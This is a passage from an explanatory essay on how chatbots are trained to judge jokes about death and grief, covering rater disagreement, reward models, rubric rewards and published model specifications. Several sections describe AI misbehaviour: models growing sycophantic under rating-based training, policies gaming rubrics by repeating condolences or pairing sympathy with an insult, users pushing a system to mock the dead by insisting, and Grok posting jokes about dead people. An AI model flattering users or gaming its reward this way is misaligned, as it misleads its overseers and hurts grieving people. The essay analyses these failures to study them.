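The rule can give odd results, because adding a reply that nobody ranks first can change the winner. Suppose 100 raters compare the joke, the plain reply and a sermon on loss. Sixty rank the joke first, the plain reply second and the sermon last. The other forty think any joke is wrong here, and rank the plain reply first, the sermon second and the joke last. The joke gets 60 per cent of the vote against each alternative, so it averages 60 per cent. The plain reply gets 40 per cent against the joke and 100 per cent against the sermon,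 so it averages 70 per cent and wins. Without the sermon, the joke would have won.

In this case, the extra option let the 40 show how far down they ranked the joke, so the count partly reflected how strongly they felt, but only because of which other replies were on the list. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 pretend to prefer the sermon to the plain reply, the plain reply falls to 40, the sermon rises to 50, and the joke wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Paid raters seldom care enough to try, but rival football fans rating a public chatbot might.

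Even with hidden context, the ranking matches the average effect if people's opinions vary in the same way around every reply. Jokes about tragedies don't fit that condition, because most people react similarly to a plain condolence, while their reactions to a joke vary widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can recover the average effect in every case from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula therefore wouldn't guarantee the right answer about the flood joke.

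### How much raters disagree

People agree fairly well on whether something is a joke but hardly at all on how funny it is. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes HaHackathon, a contest in detecting humour and offence. Twenty Americans judged each of its 10,000 short texts, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. Agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) was 0.74 on whether the writer meant to be funny, 0.52 on how offensive the text was, and 0.12 on how funny it was. Agreement on offence may be lower for jokes alone, since the collection also included thousands of ordinary tweets that hardly anyone would mind.

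Systems in the contest also had to predict which jokes would divide the raters. The best system got an F1 score of 0.630. A system that called every joke divisive would have scored 0.624, as calculated from the published results. Language models have improved a lot since 2021, but the result suggests that a joke's wording may contain little information about who will dislike it.

Some of the disagreement follows age and gender. In *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), Meaney, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings from 1,821 people. Men tended to find texts a little funnier than women did, and women were more often personally offended. Women also gave lower humour ratings to texts they considered generally offensive, but men showed almost no such link unless the text offended them personally. One of the 40 texts on which the two groups differed most was a pun about blinding children,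 which women rated 2.2 for offence and men 0.17. Older raters also linked offence to lower humour more strongly than younger raters did. A developer who hired mostly young men as raters would therefore probably get a reward that was more tolerant of cruel jokes.

Beliefs can matter more than such categories. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, including a joke in which a white traveller to Africa says she needn't worry about AIDS. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more racist (0.53), and people who valued the freedom to offend rated them as less racist (−0.47). Race made less difference,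 with Black raters giving the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59.

A second study by the same researchers, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found the same pattern for racist beliefs, though less strongly. A panel with a suitable mix of races and genders can therefore still be heavily skewed, and few employers would ask raters about such beliefs.

People also disagree about whole conversations. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot, then discarded the work of 19 careless raters. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, and disagreed with the majority on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent, the experts saw a danger that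 most raters didn't, and in 4 per cent the reverse was true. The questions covered matters such as political endorsements as well as harm, so the experts may have been applying company policy more strictly, and the gap doesn't prove that the public misses harm. But a chatbot trained on the experts' labels would be quite different from one trained on the majority's.

Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If 70 per cent of a population accepts a joke and 30 per cent objects to it, there is a 34 per cent chance that three raters drawn at random will all accept it. The data would then show unanimous approval, with no sign of the disagreement.

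The PRISM dataset covers far more of the world. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on subjects they thought controversial. Nearly everyone wanted chatbots to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance scores for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. The average score for that was 54, with scores spread widely on both sides. Even this sample was mostly white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

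### Asking the people affected

If most raters have never been the target of a certain kind of joke, a developer could ask people who have. Much of the recent work that does this is about disability, and it deals more with ableist language, which demeans disabled people, than with humour.

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) compared how four language models and human annotators judged remarks about autistic people. The models recognised language related to autism but often missed what was offensive about it. They tended to react to particular words, whereas the humans considered the context, who was speaking and what effect the remark might have. A judge of jokes would need to consider these things too.

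Disabled people don't always prefer human judgement, however. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, gathered explanations of ableist language from trained members of the disability community and from GPT-4o, then had disabled participants assess both. The participants agreed with the two equally often but significantly preferred the model's explanations for their consistent narrative and accessible style, though they also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human ones. The two studies are compatible, because a model may fail to detect an insult on its own but explain it well once someone has pointed it out. The preference for GPT-4o's style also suggests a problem with training on comparisons. Raters who find two answers equally correct may choose the smoother one, and the reward model will then be trained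 to score smooth writing higher.

Experts and other people can also differ about what helps. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice on abuse carried out through phones and other technology. The study didn't find that participants felt more able to act on replies that experts had marked as perfect. Experts marked few replies as perfect, so the study could have missed a real link. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a panel of counsellors will judge replies the way the people they counsel would.

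The group of people chosen to compare replies can also easily be too narrow. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), an audit of ableism in Western and Indian language models, notes that research on disability bias in AI has mostly considered Western settings. Disabled people in Delhi and Denver may object to different jokes, and their judgments can't replace those of people who are grieving.

### Whether models can replace the raters

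Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge replies, often against written criteria. But the models' judgments of jokes match people's poorly. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds that people had played of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player completes a sentence with the funniest of ten cards, most of them rude. They gave five models the same choices twice, in different orders: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

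The models picked the player's card between 13 and 18 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and ignoring the sentence and always choosing the card that other players had picked most often would succeed 19 per cent of the time. The study has only one player's choice per round, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first. It might not be often, since the HaHackathon raters agreed so little on funniness.

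Pairs of models chose the same card in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, and this agreement is harder to excuse. It arose partly because the models shared habits. Four of the five chose cards about bodily functions 31 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people. All five chose cards about identity, such as race or disability, only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for people, although their instructions allowed them to be politically incorrect. The models also favoured certain positions in the list, such as the third card for DeepSeek and the last for Grok.

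Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the models less likely to favour transgressive jokes. If so, a model trained on their ratings would learn the same bias, along with their preference for toilet humour. A bias against jokes about identity might suit a developer who wants to protect vulnerable groups, but it would fail some users, such as a disabled woman joking about her own wheelchair. Models newer than these five may do better.

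### Choosing whose votes count

Developers who must choose among raters can do so openly with the method proposed in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). The developer specifies a jury by deciding how many seats go to people with particular characteristics. A model learns to predict how each person in an existing dataset would judge a new text. The system then repeatedly draws juries that match the specification, predicts each juror's verdict, averages the verdicts within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

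For the flood joke, a jury of 12 could reserve six seats for people like the 30 whom it hurt, which would make the choice of voters visible. If jurors scored the joke by its effect on them, the average would be (6 × 1 + 6 × (−5)) / 12, or −2. A simple vote would be tied at six to six and would not record how strongly the jurors felt, as numerical scores do.

The method needs a dataset that records who each rater is and includes enough people from every group given a seat on the jury. Developers must therefore collect sensitive information about religion, disability or bereavement, which raters may not want to give. A model predicts each juror's verdict, and the juror never sees the reply. Most importantly, someone has to decide how to allocate the seats. Sap and colleagues' findings suggest that allocating them by race or gender alone would miss much of the disagreement, and a company could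 choose a jury that was sure to approve of its product. Publishing the allocation would at least let outsiders object.

### Predicting a spread of judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply. Two replies might have the same average score, but the one people disagree about has a wider range. The developer can then reward each reply according to the low end of its range, so that a joke that delights most people but horrifies a few gets a lower reward than a reply everyone finds acceptable.

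They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. They then gave the reward model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often, on harmless prompts, it gave the higher score to the reply that raters had found more helpful.

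| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores didn't help by itself. The version in the table did worse than the standard model until the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, which more than halved the version's errors. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which makes it more clear-cut than disagreement about a joke.

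Training a policy on the bottom 1 per cent of reactions would make it seldom joke, because almost any joke bothers one person in 100. It could also penalise a frank reply about being gay because a few raters disapprove of gay people. A wide range of reactions shows that people disagree, but not who has the better reason. And because the method learns from comparisons, it can't reliably determine whether the 30 people who disliked the flood joke were hurt or just didn't find it funny.

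### Adapting to the user

If people's tastes differ so much, the chatbot could learn each user's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who came back two years later to talk to four versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing which was which. (Some participants got a larger model for the version that relied on a written description.)

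The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the raters' choices. For the personalised version, they also learned a short set of numbers for each participant from that person's earlier ratings and added it to the input ahead of the conversation.

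| Version | Favourite first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with the user's own numbers | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. Knowing the individual added only about 1.5 points. The written descriptions seem to have done badly largely because they led to shorter replies, which participants liked less. The gain could be bigger for humour, where people differ more than on most subjects, but the experiment didn't test jokes separately.

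Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by about 0.6 points. Participants rewarded both traits in conversations that lasted minutes. Someone mocking a dead footballer would presumably also enjoy a chatbot that agrees and acts like a friend.

A system that adapts to its users needs information about them, and people care how it gets that information. Participants found methods based on what they had deliberately told the system much more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods that infer their tastes from, for example, their chat history or psychological traits (53). The facts that would most help a system be tactful are often the most private. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of disabled people who use chatbots or have cut back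 on them, treats a chatbot's memory of a disability as a privacy question. A user who mentions an illness while asking about train tickets may not want it to shape every later joke.

A user's tastes can also change suddenly. A profile built from a year of black jokes is a bad guide to what the user wants on the day their brother dies. Two years on, 92 per cent of the PRISM-X participants agreed that their original description of how a chatbot should behave still reflected their preferences. This suggests that general preferences are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that they stay the same during grief.

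Developers can't easily test personal tact with simulated users either. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Its average ranking of the four versions was similar to the humans'. But even when given the participant's real conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69 per cent of the time.

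### Whose judgement should decide

When every rater gets one vote, nobody has to decide whose pain is worth more, and a small group has less power to impose its taste on millions of users. These are good reasons to use the majority's view for ordinary questions of tone, such as whether a pun suits a question about tax. But a minority consistently hurt by one kind of joke will be outvoted every time, and collecting more votes makes this result more certain.

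The people a joke is aimed at suffer the harm it does, and they often recognise an insult that others miss, so there is a strong case for giving their judgements extra weight. However, a system that gives more weight to stronger feelings encourages people to exaggerate them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A few believers who can't bear any joke about their church could stop a chatbot from joking about it with everyone, including other members who would have laughed. Mourners disagree in the same way, since some families tell jokes at the wake and others never forgive a person who does.

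A private joke about the user's own life usually affects the user most, and it would be condescending to refuse a dying man jokes about his illness because healthy raters found them upsetting. This argument for personalisation fails when the joke is about somebody else. The user who asked Grok to offend Manchester United supporters got a reply he liked, and a chatbot perfectly personalised to him would have produced it sooner.

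A sensible developer would probably rely on users' own tastes for jokes about themselves, give extra weight to the opinions of the people a joke targets when it could reach them, and otherwise follow the preferences of a broad and varied panel. A private request for a joke about a real disaster is harder to judge, because the only person present wants the joke and the victims' families may never find out.

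## Scoring replies against written rules

A developer can write a rule, such as "do not make light of a death the user is grieving", and reward replies for following it. Anyone can read the rule and object to it. Raters who choose between two jokes, by contrast, don't have to explain their choices, and a developer who thinks the majority is wrong about grief can do little except look for other raters. Training requires a score for every reply and produces far more replies than people could read, so developers usually have another language model, called a judge model, decide whether each reply breaks the rule.

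### Predicting broken rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built to answer questions with the help of web searches. The researchers wrote 23 short rules for it. One forbids threats, and another forbids stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups. They turned the rules into a reward in four steps:

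1. They showed a paid participant one rule and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it.
2. The participant then reported whether it had.
3. The researchers trained a rule model on these reports. Given a rule and a conversation, it estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule.
4. During training, the reward for each reply combined the average of its rule scores with a prediction of how much raters would like it.

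The average treats all the rules as equally important. A reply that certainly breaks one of 23 rules and keeps the rest loses about 4 per cent of the rule score, whether it gives financial advice or insults somebody. (The researchers rescaled the rule and preference scores before adding them, so the effect on the final reward also depended on how much each score usually varied.)

To choose among several finished replies, they used a stricter formula. It multiplies the probabilities that a reply follows each rule, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of rules. A reply that is certain to break one rule scores zero, however much raters would have liked it. A developer who wants to rule out some jokes altogether would prefer this formula.

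Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8 per cent of conversations. However, the training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (small slights against a group), or with those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on the more upsetting rules to protect the participants, and Sparrow's searches sometimes found web pages that supported a stereotype. Many of the raters who chose the better reply had also never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them. The low overall figure is therefore weak evidence that the training prevents jokes at the expense of vulnerable groups.

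The experiment gives better support for writing specific rules. In 1,078 conversations, participants tried to make an earlier version of the chatbot break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations. Their agreement was 0.53 out of 1 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule, and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. Given one good and one bad conversation, a model that checked specific rules ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a general classifier trained on the same conversations.

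But specific rules miss harms that nobody thought of. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule revealed a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

Rules about single replies also miss patterns across many replies. Glaese and colleagues asked Sparrow questions about people from different groups without giving it enough information to answer. On a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 is always stereotyped, Sparrow's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, and it rose more for some subjects, including disability and age. A chatbot could similarly write slapstick jokes that each pass every rule but make the clumsy character disabled more often than chance would explain.

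### Letting a model apply the principles

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that DeepMind needed more than 14,000 conversations labelled by people to train Sparrow. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic tried to do without human labels for harm by writing a short list of principles and having a language model use them to compare replies. A reward model then learned from these comparisons much as it would from human ones.

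The researchers report that this produced a relatively harmless assistant that didn't evade difficult questions. It was meant to explain its objections to harmful requests. The method also makes the rules cheaper to change, because the developer can rewrite a principle and have the model compare the replies again instead of paying people to relabel them.

The principles could be very general, though. Mu and colleagues object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. When the user jokes that her late father would have appreciated the caterer's failure to turn up, a judge told to pick the less harmful reply might well choose B, the formal condolence, over A, the gentle joke, because nothing in B could hurt anyone. It would probably also pick B for the user close to panic, so the policy would learn to be formal with both.

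One remedy is to attach rules to particular situations. ProsocialDialog, a dataset published in 2022, pairs conversations in which one speaker says something objectionable with short social rules that apply to the remark. A judge could use such rules to explain why a chatbot shouldn't join in when a user mocks disaster victims. They would be less useful for choosing between A and B, since neither the user nor the chatbot has said anything objectionable.

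### Small true-or-false statements

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, divided their rules into statements that are either true or false of a reply. For example, the reply contains a short apology, or it criticises the user's morals. A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is:

r(x, y) = h(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here h is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Most of the features φᵢ are the judge's probabilities, and each weight wᵢ is positive if its feature is desirable and negative if it is undesirable.

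The researchers applied this to requests about erotic content, hate speech, crime and self-harm. They wanted a brief, neutral refusal for most unsafe requests, but a gentler reply when users wrote about wanting to hurt themselves. That reply had to acknowledge the user's emotional state in an "empathetic apology" and gently encourage them to seek help, without prescribing solutions or listing particular services. In one experiment, some human raters had favoured replies with the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries.

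The rules required a quite specific kind of sympathy. Few people in distress would notice the difference between "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" and "I'm really bummed to hear you say that", but the first counted in a reply's favour and the second counted against it, because it claims a human emotion.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. They then adjusted the weights to minimise the average of this quantity over pairs of replies:

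max( 0, 1 + r(x, worse) − r(x, better) )

It is zero if the better reply wins by at least one point, and positive otherwise.

Members of the research team compared the results without knowing which model had written each reply. They found that 97 per cent of replies from the model trained this way contained nothing unsafe. A model trained on human safety ratings reached 100 per cent, but it refused harmless requests much more often.

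The style of the self-harm replies was poor at first. Mu and colleagues improved it by raising the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number. A developer who wants tactful replies to bereaved users may likewise need prompts from such users to make up a much larger share of training than of ordinary traffic.

The method also needs a capable judge. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled, the smallest judge was right 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. The largest was 98 per cent accurate in judging whether an apology acknowledged the user's emotions and 99 per cent accurate on insulting language.

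Those figures probably overestimate how well it would judge jokes. A model wrote the test replies to display particular features, and "That's a stupid question" is a much plainer insult than "Maybe the caterer had met your father". Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, and suggest relying on human preferences for qualities that are hard to define.

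### Rubrics for questions without an answer key

Developers have since used the same idea more widely. A rubric is a list of written criteria with points attached, like a teacher's marking scheme. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rewards built from criteria written for a particular prompt. In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the reply meets each of k criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum:

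r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y)

Each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Scoring a maths problem with a known answer is a special case of rubric scoring, with correctness as the only criterion. Much recent reinforcement learning has used this kind of reward, which a simple program can compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that it works only where there is a correct answer to check against. A condolence has none, so rubrics are attractive for this kind of conversation.

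*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several such systems. One, called QuRL, takes criteria for each open-ended question from material on the web. In another experiment, researchers scored replies by correctness when the question had a known answer and with rubrics when it was open-ended. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. These studies mostly concern answering questions and reasoning. They show that researchers can use rubrics to train a model where answers are hard to check, but a good answer to a scientific question is easier to describe in advance than a good reply to a mourner's joke.

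### Scoring the funeral replies

A simple rubric for the cancelled caterer might have three criteria:

- The reply acknowledges the loss: +2.
- It fits the user's tone: +1.
- It mocks the dead: −4.

Reply A is a gentle joke with a word of sympathy, reply B is a formal condolence, and reply C insults the father. The user is joking in context 1 and close to panic in context 2.

| Reply | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 1, with the tone misread |
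|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C | 1 − 4 = −3 | −4 | −4 |

Under the rubric, reply A ranks first in context 1 and reply B ranks first in context 2, while reply C ranks last in both. A score based on the reply alone couldn't change the ranking between contexts.

The last column shows the scores if the judge misses the joke in context 1 and concludes that the user is solemn. A loses its point for tone and B gains one, so B ranks above A. With β at 0.5, the correct scores multiply the odds of A over B by about 7.4 under the best policy for the training objective, and the incorrect scores divide them by the same amount. C stays far behind either way. The rubric therefore guards fairly well against C even with an unreliable judge, but choosing correctly between A and B requires a good one.

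Occasional mistakes matter less, because training responds to the average reward. If the judge gets the tone wrong 20 per cent of the time at random, A still scores 0.6 points more than B on average, and its odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. Taking the majority answer from five runs of the judge could reduce the error rate to about 6 per cent, but only if the errors are independent. A judge that never recognises deadpan humour will usually give the same wrong answer all five times.

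The penalty of −4 is also a choice. If a developer set the weights by Mu and colleagues' method, using only these three replies, the penalty for mocking the dead could be zero. Two points for acknowledging the loss and one for tone would rank the replies correctly in both contexts, with gaps of at least one point, because C happens to contain no condolence. The policy could then write, "I'm so sorry about your dad. Maybe the caterer had met him." In context 1, that reply would score 3, the same as A, instead of the −1 it would score with the −4 penalty.

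Mu and colleagues reduced this risk by generating bad replies with varied faults. A developer would need to do the same here and include replies that open with a condolence and then insult the user. Even then, the fitting only requires an insulting reply to score one point lower than a better reply, although an insult is much worse than an awkward tone. The developer would have to require a larger gap or set the weight for insults by hand.

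### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but a chatbot can still break the published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, in what the company calls a chain of command. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the chatbot to roast them. The request conflicts with a rule against abuse, but that rule has lower authority, so the user's wishes generally take priority. OpenAI argues that it would be judging moral questions very broadly if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

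This approach is sensible when users want to be insulted themselves. But the users who asked Grok for its football posts wanted it to insult other people, including the dead, and nobody can consent on their behalf. A ranking of instructions only determines which instructions the chatbot follows, so a developer needs further rules to protect people who gave none.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes goals for handling distress that the company had made more explicit in the Model Spec. The model should respond with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, avoid endorsing unfounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and look for indirect signs that a user may be suicidal. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. Such a rule would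 apply to the request in which a user called Diogo Jota his brother's killer.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on reasons. *Claude's constitution*, whose main named writers are Askell and Carlsmith and to which some Claude models contributed, describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic states in *Claude's new constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. The company thinks that explaining its intentions makes training more likely to instil good values, though it warns that Claude's replies may not always live up to them.

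OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, including some on personality and tone. Each conversation came with a short rubric. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored each reply from 1 to 7 using the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. The researchers took the median of five scores and counted 6 or 7 as compliance.

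GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, so some improvement was to be expected.

Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously. The conversations were simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model, and the percentages don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. There were fewer than three conversations per clause, so a model could respond badly to requests for cruel comedy and its total score would barely change.

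### OpenAI's work on users in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 post reports a more detailed effort on three subjects: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. The company developed detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train the model and measure the results.

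It then tested an updated version of GPT-5. An automated judge compared the update with the previous GPT-5 in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Replies that followed the guides, before and after (automated) | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% |
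| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimated that replies that fell short of its guides became 65 to 80 per cent less common in real use. It cautioned that the relevant conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the numbers. In a typical week, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

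The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the replies improved, because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. The automated scores mainly show that the model learned to follow the guides, which is useful only if the guides are right. All the measurements come from OpenAI, which chose the conversations and worked with the clinicians, so an independent test would be more convincing. The two columns can't be compared directly, because they use different older models as the baseline.

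The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If they had each approved of half the replies at random, they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, but it limits how precisely anyone can judge whether a model's reply was right.

Ordinary grief wasn't one of the three subjects, so a chatbot could do well on all of them and still make a clumsy joke to someone whose father had just died.

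OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update for risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when something a user said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. It also had a model write short notes, called safety summaries, that carry such information from one conversation to another. In internal tests of long conversations, safe replies increased by 50 per cent in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases involving harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the 50 per cent increase could be from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent.

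A chatbot also needs this ability to be tactful. A request for a joke about plane crashes means something different if the user mentioned a week earlier that her sister died in one. However, OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, so they presumably wouldn't record an ordinary bereavement. This is good for the user's privacy but makes the chatbot less able to avoid the joke.

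### When rules conflict

A comedian might ask a chatbot for a joke about a real disaster to use on stage. Separate rules require the chatbot to help users with creative work and to respect victims. A rubric resolves this conflict by adding up the points a reply earns under each rule.

Suppose the rules also give five points for doing what the user asked. A joke that mocks the victims gets five for the request and one for tone but loses four for mocking the dead, for a total of 2. A joke about the officials who ignored the warnings gets 6, and a refusal gets 0. The policy will then favour the joke about the officials, which a good comedy writer would probably have suggested too.

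But if the user insists on a joke that mocks the victims, the joke about the officials no longer fulfils the request. The cruel joke scores 2 and the refusal scores 0, so with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the cruel joke over the refusal by about 55. Users can therefore get the system to mock the dead by insisting.

The developer could raise the penalty from 4 to 7, which would lower the cruel joke's score to −1. But suppose another comedian is writing about his own father's funeral and wants a line about how stingy his father was. That joke also mocks the dead, so it would also score −1, and the chatbot would learn to refuse it. No single penalty handles both requests well. The rubric needs to account for whose death it is, and the judge has to believe what the user says about it.

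Users can't overcome a strict ban on mocking the dead by asking more insistently, which is an advantage over adding points. A developer might reasonably accept losing some good jokes to get that protection in public posts, which victims' families may see. The ban is harder to justify in a private conversation with a bereaved son.

### Words that leave the decision to the judge

A judge applying a rule against "insensitive" jokes must first decide whose feelings count. If the judge considers only the people in the conversation, Grok's post about the Munich air disaster hurt nobody, because the user had asked for it. If the judge considers everyone who might ever read the reply, almost any joke about death is insensitive to somebody. The result depends mainly on this decision, and the written rule adds little.

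More specific wording helps, as the better agreement among Sparrow's raters suggests. For example, the developer could ask whether the reply makes a joke at the expense of a real person who has died, which a judge can usually answer from the text. But suppose the chatbot tells the user in context 1 that her father "would have loved this, once he finally got here". A judge applying the rule literally would subtract four points because this is a joke at a dead man's expense, even though it is an affectionate answer to her own joke about his lateness.

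The developer can add an exception for affectionate jokes that follow the mourner's lead, but "affectionate" is about as vague as "insensitive", so the rule still depends on the judge's understanding of the conversation. Adding details to the rules, such as specifying that absent relatives count, can reduce the need for judgement but can't remove it.

### Sympathy as a way to collect points

A criterion that rewards acknowledging a loss will reward it in every reply. If the user in context 2 exchanges ten messages with the chatbot about sandwich platters, a policy can earn two points per reply by repeating its condolences. The user would probably find this tiresome by the third message, but the judge may not penalize it because it scores one reply at a time.

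The funeral rubric also gives no credit for helping to find lunch for the sixty guests. A reply that offered beautiful condolences but ignored the catering problem would score as highly as B in context 2.

Mu and colleagues' rule calling for an empathetic apology could encourage the same habit, because any sentence that acknowledges the user's feelings satisfies it. Their tests measured how often the model's replies contained the right elements, but they didn't ask people in distress whether the replies felt kind. The combined reward may limit the problem, since the part trained on human judgements of helpfulness would probably penalise a reply that only apologised.

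Better criteria would also reduce it. The developer could give the two points only when the user first mentions the death, add points for solving the practical problem, and subtract points for repeated condolences. Each correction fixes a fault someone has already noticed, so the developer has to keep reading the replies to find others.

### The judge's own habits

Judge models have biases, such as the one toward toilet humour in the Cards Against Humanity study, and training can pass these on to the policy. A rubric may not correct such a bias, because the judge still determines whether a joke "fits the user's tone".

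The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. It may have followed the rules best, but a model that misinterprets a clause could break it as a chatbot and then approve the reply as a judge. The researchers had people review every rubric, which should catch some of these errors. Repeating part of the test with a judge from another company would help show whether any remain.

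Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases. They recommend measuring those biases and also using human data. For jokes about vulnerable groups, a useful check would be to give the judge model the same joke about several groups and see whether its scores change without good reason.

### Examples, reasons and experts

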